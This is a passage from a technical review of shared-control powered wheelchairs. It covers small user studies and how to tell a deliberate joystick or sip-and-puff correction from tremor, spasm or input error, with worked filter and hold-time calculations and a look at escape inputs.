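Loke and colleagues tested the systems with four people who use powered wheelchairs every day. One was a 65-year-old man with ALS, a disease that progressively weakens the muscles. Another, aged 64, had a high spinal cord injury and drove with a sip-and-puff device. A 29-year-old man with cerebral palsy and impaired vision and hearing used a joystick with his left hand and held a sight cane in his right. The fourth man drove with a head array, but the study's chair couldn't meet his seating needs and he completed only one driving session, so he isn't in the table.

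The others drove in three sessions, with no assistance, with LUCI, and with LUCI and REACT together. Their tasks included doorways, ramps, reversing, and docking beside a bed. They drove in a busy hospital space where other people were having physical therapy. The researchers counted collisions, drop-offs, and their own emergency stops as safety incidents.

| Driver | Incidents: unassisted | LUCI | LUCI + REACT | Safe trials: unassisted | LUCI | LUCI + REACT |
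|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALS, joystick | 3 | 3 | 2 | 94% | 94% | 94% |
| Spinal cord injury, sip-and-puff | 16 | 9 | 3 | 72% | 83% | 92% |
| Cerebral palsy, joystick | 33 | 4 | 7 | 55% | 85% | 80% |

The measured benefit was largest for the two drivers who had the most trouble unaided. REACT may have helped the sip-and-puff user because his device gave him only four commands, and REACT could steer in the directions between them. For the man with cerebral palsy, LUCI alone did slightly better. With one person in each row, a difference of three incidents could easily be due to chance.

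Loke and colleagues did not time corrections. Docking beside a bed would have been a good task for timing them, because the driver wants to approach the object that LUCI guards against. But the paper groups docking with other precision tasks, so its results don't show how long drivers struggled at the bed or how they reached it.

Joystick bouts, or periods of continuous input, give some indirect evidence. REACT led to fewer and longer bouts only in precision tasks for the man with ALS, and only on inclines for the head-array user. The other two drivers showed this improvement in most kinds of task. LUCI alone and the combined system never both made a driver's input choppier.

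Loke and colleagues treat fewer, longer bouts as an improvement, but a long bout can also mean the user is struggling, such as when they hold the stick forward while LUCI stops the chair short of the bed. Incidents also fell, so real improvement is the likelier explanation overall, though users may still have struggled with particular tasks.

Disagreement between the user's command and the modified one was generally higher with either kind of assistance than without it. REACT changed the direction of commands slightly more than LUCI alone did, but both reduced their size by similar amounts. The assistance sometimes felt helpful despite the greater disagreement. On a scale from 1 to 7, the man with cerebral palsy rated his comfort at 2 or 3 without assistance, 5 or 6 with LUCI, and 6 or 7 with REACT added. He and the sip-and-puff user also said they had begun to change how they drove to make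 use of the assistance.

He rated his performance and confidence highest with REACT, but his rating for how often he would do the tasks in his own surroundings was lowest with it, at 34.7% compared with 41.3% in the other two conditions. Loke and colleagues suggest that unexpected turns may have disoriented him because of his impaired vision. In the final session, participants tried settings that changed how quickly REACT engaged. He preferred a less aggressive setting and said that less redirection made the chair easier to use.

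An adjustable threshold may be more useful to him than another button, since both his hands were occupied. A display of REACT's steering direction is also of limited use to someone who can't see it well. A lower threshold relies more on LUCI, which slows the chair but mostly lets the driver choose the direction. He would have to steer around more obstacles himself, but unexpected turns would disorient him less often.

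## Telling a correction from tremor and unintended motion

A joystick signal doesn't show whether the user meant it, and several kinds of involuntary movement can look like a correction.

Tremor is the easiest involuntary movement to recognize because it is rhythmic. In setting up a tremor filter for joystick users, Dicianno assumed frequencies of 3 to 5 hertz (cycles per second) for people with multiple sclerosis, 3 to 7 for Parkinson's disease, and 2 to 8 for other tremors caused by illness. Mahajan, Spaeth and colleagues (2014), in *Preliminary evaluation of a variable compliance joystick for people with multiple sclerosis*, report that deliberate joystick movements are typically below 2 hertz, so there is almost no gap in frequency between them and the slowest tremors. They also cite estimates that 75% of people with multiple sclerosis have a tremor and that it incapacitates 10%.

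Other movements are less regular. A spasm can push the joystick as far as it goes and hold it there. Athetosis, a slow involuntary writhing, can resemble ordinary steering. A tired hand may push less and less, or sag to one side, and a bump in the floor can jolt the arm. Even a deliberate push can mislead the software if it comes at the wrong moment. Xi and Shino (2020), in *Shared Control of an Electric Wheelchair Considering Physical Functions and Driving Motivation*, note that people with very weak muscles often give input too early or too late. A push to the right to avoid an obstacle the chair has already passed looks just like a push towards a door on the right.

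### Low-pass filters

How much a low-pass filter weakens a tremor depends on the tremor's frequency and the filter's cutoff. For the simplest kind, a first-order filter,

share of tremor remaining = 1 / √(1 + (tremor frequency / cutoff)²).

When the user moves the stick to a new position and holds it there, the filtered signal takes 0.37/f seconds to cover 90% of the change, where f is the filter's cutoff frequency in hertz.

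| Cutoff | 3 Hz tremor remaining | 4 Hz tremor remaining | 7 Hz tremor remaining | Time to pass 90% of a deliberate push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 Hz | 16% | 12% | 7% | 0.73 s |
| 1 Hz | 32% | 24% | 14% | 0.37 s |
| 2 Hz | 55% | 45% | 27% | 0.18 s |
| 3 Hz | 71% | 60% | 39% | 0.12 s |

These values are calculated. A correction doesn't always need 90% of the push. In the two-door example with a linear blend at α = 0.3, the required deflection is 0.43. With a 1 Hz filter, a full push from the centre reaches that in 0.09 seconds and a half push in 0.31 seconds, so the same filter delays the weaker user more than three times as long.

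A 1 Hz low-pass filter gives little protection against a spasm. If a spasm pushes the stick fully to the right and holds it there, the filter's output reaches 85% of full deflection after 0.3 seconds and over 99% after a second. Athetoid movements and hand drift are slow, so they pass through almost unchanged.

Dicianno's rigid joystick has a 100 Hz low-pass filter against road vibration, which adds only a few milliseconds of delay. But if a jolt from a door sill swings the user's arm for a fifth of a second, that movement is far too slow for the filter to remove. Users are also likely to make genuine corrections in doorways.

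Commercial wheelchairs have settings for the same purpose. *Simple Programming Adjustments for Power Wheelchair Success* (2025), a guide from the manufacturer Sunrise Medical, describes tremor dampening as a setting that lowers the joystick's sensitivity. Alberta Health Services' *Clinician Tip Sheet* (2019) advises clinicians to match tremor dampening, turn sensitivity, the dead zone and the joystick's throw (how far the stick travels) to the client. Lower sensitivity affects corrections as well as tremor, so a clinician fitting a shared-control chair would need to check both how steadily the user drives and whether they can still reverse a turn.

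### Filters that follow the tremor

In *Standard Deviation Based Weighted Average Function for Reducing Tremor Disturbance* (2007), Lu, Liu and colleagues tried to remove tremor more selectively. In a simulation, their method reduced the disturbance to a wheelchair's movement by 13% to 22% in three conditions but increased it by 12% in a fourth.

An adaptive notch filter continuously estimates the tremor's frequency and removes only a narrow band around it. In principle, this delays deliberate movements much less than a low-pass filter does. Dicianno tested one on five people with tremor, who steered a virtual wheelchair around left and right turns 20 times with each of three joystick set-ups. With a rigid joystick, they took 32.4 seconds on average without the filter and 39.1 seconds with it, a statistically significant difference. They left the track about equally often with and without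 the filter.

Dicianno suggests that the filter may have damped some intended movements, even though it included a stage meant to prevent this. The study had only five participants, with four different diagnoses, so it can't settle whether such filters work. But the result indicates that a filter can slow its user down without making their driving more accurate.

Steadying the arm avoids the delay in software. REMAP's *Control of tremor* describes a magnetic wristband given to a wheelchair user with a severe forearm tremor. The magnet held his wrist against a steel plate on the arm of the chair firmly enough to suppress the tremor, but he could still lift his hand away easily. Researchers have also built a motorized elbow brace that suppresses tremor while letting voluntary movement through. *Voluntary-Driven Elbow Orthosis with Speed-Controlled Tremor Suppression* reports that the brace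 removed more than 99% of the tremor's power and less than 1% of the voluntary signal's, but it had not yet been tried on people with tremor. Herrnstadt, McKeown and Menon (2019), in *Controlling a motorized orthosis to follow elbow volitional movement*, then tested the approach on nine people with essential tremor or Parkinson's disease, who followed targets on a screen and did not drive.

### Dead zones and hold times

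Suppose the joystick has a dead zone covering the first 20% of its travel, and the software rescales the rest. A resting hand that trembles by 0.15 of full travel to either side then has no effect. But the push needed to reverse the chair's turn at α = 0.3 rises from 0.43 to 0.54, and a user who can move the stick by only 0.15 can't drive at all. Once the user pushes past the dead zone, tremor affects the command again.

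The same idea works without a physical stick. *Intelligent Control Wheelchair Using a New Visual Joystick* describes a camera that tracks the user's hand. The middle of the camera's view is a dead zone, and a low-pass filter can also be added to suppress small movements.

With a hold time, the software counts a push as a correction only once the push has lasted for a set period. A 4 Hz tremor centred on zero spends 125 milliseconds on each side, so any longer hold time rejects it. A 2 Hz tremor requires a hold time above 250 milliseconds. But if the hand leans right by half the tremor's amplitude, a 4 Hz tremor spends 167 milliseconds of each cycle on the right. If it leans by more than the full amplitude, the stick never crosses the centre and no hold time rejects the movement.

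Tremor can also prevent a genuine correction from registering. Suppose a user pushes right to an average of 0.5, with a 4 Hz tremor of 0.3 to either side, and the software requires a deflection above 0.4 for 200 milliseconds. The stick stays above 0.4 for only about 150 milliseconds at a time. If every dip below 0.4 restarts the timer, the software never registers the correction, however long the user pushes.

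A 1 Hz low-pass filter before the timer would solve this problem by shrinking the tremor to about 0.07. The correction would then register within about 0.7 seconds, during which a chair moving at half a metre per second covers 35 centimetres. (These are calculations with invented values.)

### Setting an override threshold

No hold time separates all spasms from all corrections if their durations overlap. Suppose one user's spasms last half a second on average, and the same user's corrective pushes last 1.5 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of half a second. The table assumes an exponential distribution for the spasms, with many short ones and a few much longer, and a normal distribution for the corrections. All the durations are invented.

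| Hold time | Spasms that cancel the assistance | Corrections that end too soon to count | Distance covered during the hold at 0.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 s | 78% | 0.3% | 6 cm |
| 0.5 s | 37% | 2% | 25 cm |
| 1 s | 14% | 16% | 50 cm |
| 1.5 s | 5% | 50% | 75 cm |

Whether one second is a fair compromise depends on how often each event happens, which the percentages leave out. If the user has 50 spasms a day and the chair makes 5 wrong inferences, a hold time of half a second gives about 18 false overrides a day and one missed correction every nine days. A full second gives about 7 false overrides and nearly one missed correction every day. Better intent inference would allow a longer hold time, because a chair that is rarely wrong needs few corrections.

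A threshold based on the size of a push can fail for someone with weak muscles, who may push deliberately to at most 0.5 but have spasms that throw the stick to its stop. A threshold of 0.6 would then reject every correction and accept every spasm. For this person, a very large deflection is evidence against a correction, so it might be better to ignore it. Setting such a limit would require data on the user's normal range. *Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics* proposes profiling each user's range of joystick positions and how quickly they move the stick.

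Force is also a poor sign of disagreement on a rigid joystick. When Dicianno's eleven wheelchair users drove with the version that had a dead zone, they spent an average of 21% of their driving time pushing at least as hard as maximum output required. They had no assistance to override, so a chair that treated this force as a correction would often have been wrong.

### A model of the user's mistakes

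These defences use only the signal. Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall (2020), in *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots*, also consider what the user was probably trying to do. Ten people used a sip-and-puff device to control a simulated robot that could move along either of two axes or rotate, but only one of these at a time. The device recognized hard and soft sips and hard and soft puffs. Two of these four signals moved the robot one way or the other, and two switched it to a different kind of movement.

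Users easily give the wrong signal with a sip-and-puff device. Gopinath and colleagues point out that breath controls both movement and switching, and that people find it hard to regulate how strongly they sip or puff. Fatigue, stress and saliva in the straw make errors more likely.

Their software estimates the intended action from three things: how likely each action is at this point in the task, which signal this user would choose for it, and which signal the device would register when they tried to produce it. For each action, it calculates

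P(action) × Σ P(chosen signal | action) × P(registered signal | chosen signal),

where the sum runs over all the signals the user might have chosen. It then rescales the results to add up to 1.

The last two probabilities are specific to the user. In one test, participants saw an action and picked the matching signal, which showed how well they remembered the controls. In another, they saw an instruction such as "Soft Puff" and had to produce that signal. They had five seconds for each attempt.

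Suppose a user probably needs to switch to another kind of movement, which takes a hard puff (90%), but may want to move the robot with a soft puff (10%). Their hard puffs register as soft ones 30% of the time, and their soft puffs register correctly 95% of the time. If they never confuse the controls and the device registers a soft puff, the two explanations have weights of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The software is therefore 74% sure that the user meant a hard puff. (These numbers are invented.)

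The software intervenes when the signal it infers the user meant differs from the registered one and its uncertainty is below a preset limit. Filtered assistance blocks the registered signal, so nothing happens. Corrective assistance replaces it with the inferred signal. If either condition is not met, the registered signal passes unchanged.

Participants had 50 seconds to take the robot along a set path and turn it at one of the corners. They made 120 attempts each with no assistance, filtered assistance and corrective assistance. With corrective assistance, they had the shortest times, succeeded significantly more often and reported less workload. Successful attempts with either kind of assistance used the minimum of five switches, while some without assistance took up to three times as many.

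Times were longest with filtered assistance, but participants rated it easier and more efficient than no assistance, perhaps because they made fewer visible mistakes.

Gopinath and colleagues also simulated users with different error rates. Corrective assistance again worked best, followed by filtered assistance, but both helped less when the simulated user often confused the controls. Users therefore still need to learn which signal does what, even if the system models imperfect breathing.

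### When a correction looks like a mistake

The slow times with filtered assistance show a risk for corrections. In the experiment, switching twice in one direction had the same result as switching once in the other, so a user without assistance could take the longer way and still reach the right setting. Filtered assistance blocked those extra switches every time. In the 2021 version of the paper, Gopinath and colleagues give this as a likely reason for the delay. Some users may have chosen the longer way on purpose, and the software would have treated their choice as an error.

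Because the path was fixed, the software always had the correct route. The experiment therefore did not include a wrong inference, but the same model shows what could happen with one. In the two-door example, let p be the probability the software assigns to the user wanting the left door, and r the chance that the user's signal registers correctly. When the device registers "right", a mistake has a weight of p × (1 − r) and a genuine correction has a weight of (1 − p) × r. A mistake is the more likely explanation whenever p is greater than r.

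| Belief in the left door | Probability of a mistake, if signals are 95% reliable | If signals are 80% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 11% | 37% |
| 90% | 32% | 69% |
| 95% | 50% | 83% |
| 99% | 84% | 96% |

By this calculation, the users who most need help with their input are also the easiest to overrule. If a user's signals are 80% reliable, the software treats a signal to go right as an error once it assigns more than 80% probability to the left door. The limit on uncertainty protects the user when the two explanations are about equally likely, but not when the software assigns a high probability to the wrong one. In that case, filtered assistance would block the correction, and corrective assistance would do worse by turning the chair left when the user signals right.

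Repeating the signal can overcome a wrong belief if the software accumulates evidence, as in Bayesian goal inference, but not if it evaluates each signal from the same starting belief. If the software initially assigns a 99% probability to the left door, a user with 95% reliable signals would need two signals to make the right door more likely, and one with 80% reliable signals would need four. This assumes that errors are independent, but a long spasm or a blocked straw could produce the same wrong signal several times in a row.

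The 2020 version of the paper suggests corrective assistance for tasks where success matters most, such as crossing a street in a wheelchair. But reversing a deliberate change of direction could also be most dangerous on a street, so a designer would need very good evidence of an error before replacing the user's signal there.

Dicianno's thesis describes a related method with the same weakness. Fifteen people with spasticity or rigidity in their arms traced shapes on a screen while an algorithm corrected the cursor's distance from the line. With a standard joystick, their average error fell from 7.97 to 4.37 pixels. The algorithm worked because it had the line's position. On a wheelchair, it would correct a deliberate move towards the other door as if it were a tracking error.

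### Fitting the chair to its user

People with different involuntary movements need different wheelchair settings. Mahajan and colleagues tested this with eleven people with multiple sclerosis, who drove a virtual wheelchair with standard joystick settings and with settings fitted to them. The fitting adjusted the dead zone, the sensitivity and the direction that counted as straight ahead, and added an adaptive tremor filter. With the fitted settings, participants finished about 20% sooner and changed heading about 9% less often, but they had about as many collisions and strayed about as far from the ideal path as with the standard ones.

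This is better evidence for fitting the whole joystick than for the tremor filter, because the experiment changed all the settings at once. Participants also used the standard settings first at each visit, so practice may explain some of the gain. But their results with those settings did not differ significantly between the two visits, which suggests that any lasting effect of practice was small.

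A third version raised the joystick's sensitivity as the user tired, by 7.2% on average. It did not perform significantly better than the fitted version without this feature, perhaps because participants drove for only about 22 minutes per visit. Higher sensitivity would help a tired user make a correction with a weaker push but would also amplify tremor.

Fitted settings can go out of date quickly. Mahajan and colleagues found that the best sensitivity and dead zone differed between visits, possibly because fatigue varies with the time of day. Xi and Shino add that temperature and hand position on the device can change what a person with very weak muscles can do. A hold time that suits someone in the morning may therefore cause the wheelchair to reject their corrections in the evening.

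More information about the user's movement could make the settings less critical. In *Myoelectric Modeling of Joystick Control for Adaptive Smart Wheelchairs*, Yang, Rice and colleagues recorded electrical activity from five arm muscles while two people drove forwards, backwards, left and right. Models fitted to each person identified the manoeuvre in 95% and 90% of recordings, compared with about 80% for a shared model. Yang and colleagues propose giving the user more control when the muscle activity matches a normal pattern, and giving the chair more control when it doesn't.

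That could help distinguish a spasm from a correction made with the same joystick movement. But neither participant had a disability, so the study only distinguished between deliberate movements. The models also classified whole recordings, so the study doesn't show how soon they would recognize a correction. And if someone's deliberate movements always involve unusual muscle activity, a model based on other people would take control away at the wrong times.

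The wheelchair's surroundings can also help show whether a joystick movement was intended. Sanders, Stott and colleagues (2011), in *Expert system to interpret hand tremor and provide joystick position signals*, combined ultrasonic sensors with a system for interpreting shaky joystick movements, and suggested adjusting the level of sensor support to the circumstances. If the sensors detect that a push would drive the chair into a wall, the push is probably unintended. Sensors are less useful in the two-door example, where both directions are safe.

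### A separate way out

An escape input avoids part of the trade-off because the user doesn't have to make every correction with the joystick. In the spasm example, a designer could choose the 1.5-second hold time, which lets only 5% of spasms cancel the assistance. Half of corrective pushes would then end too soon to cancel it, but the user could press a button instead.

A separate switch works best for someone who has a second movement that they control well and that their spasms don't affect. A person with a tremor in one hand might press the switch with the other hand, or with their head. But a whole-body spasm may press the switch too, in which case the switch needs its own hold time, which brings back the delay. An accidental press does less harm if it suspends only the steering help and leaves collision protection on, as REACT's button does.

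Letting go of the joystick is also an escape input on chairs that stop when the stick returns to its centre. It needs no extra switch, but a user whose hand clenches during a spasm may be unable to let go.

The escape input fails for people who don't notice that the chair is heading for the wrong door, or can't reach the switch in time. It is also hard to design for someone with only one reliable movement. A sip-and-puff user could signal an escape with a special pattern, such as two hard sips in a row, but the user also steers the chair by breath. If each sip registers correctly 95% of the time, the pattern works on 90% of attempts. At 80% reliability it works on only 64%, and each failed attempt may send the chair an unintended steering command.
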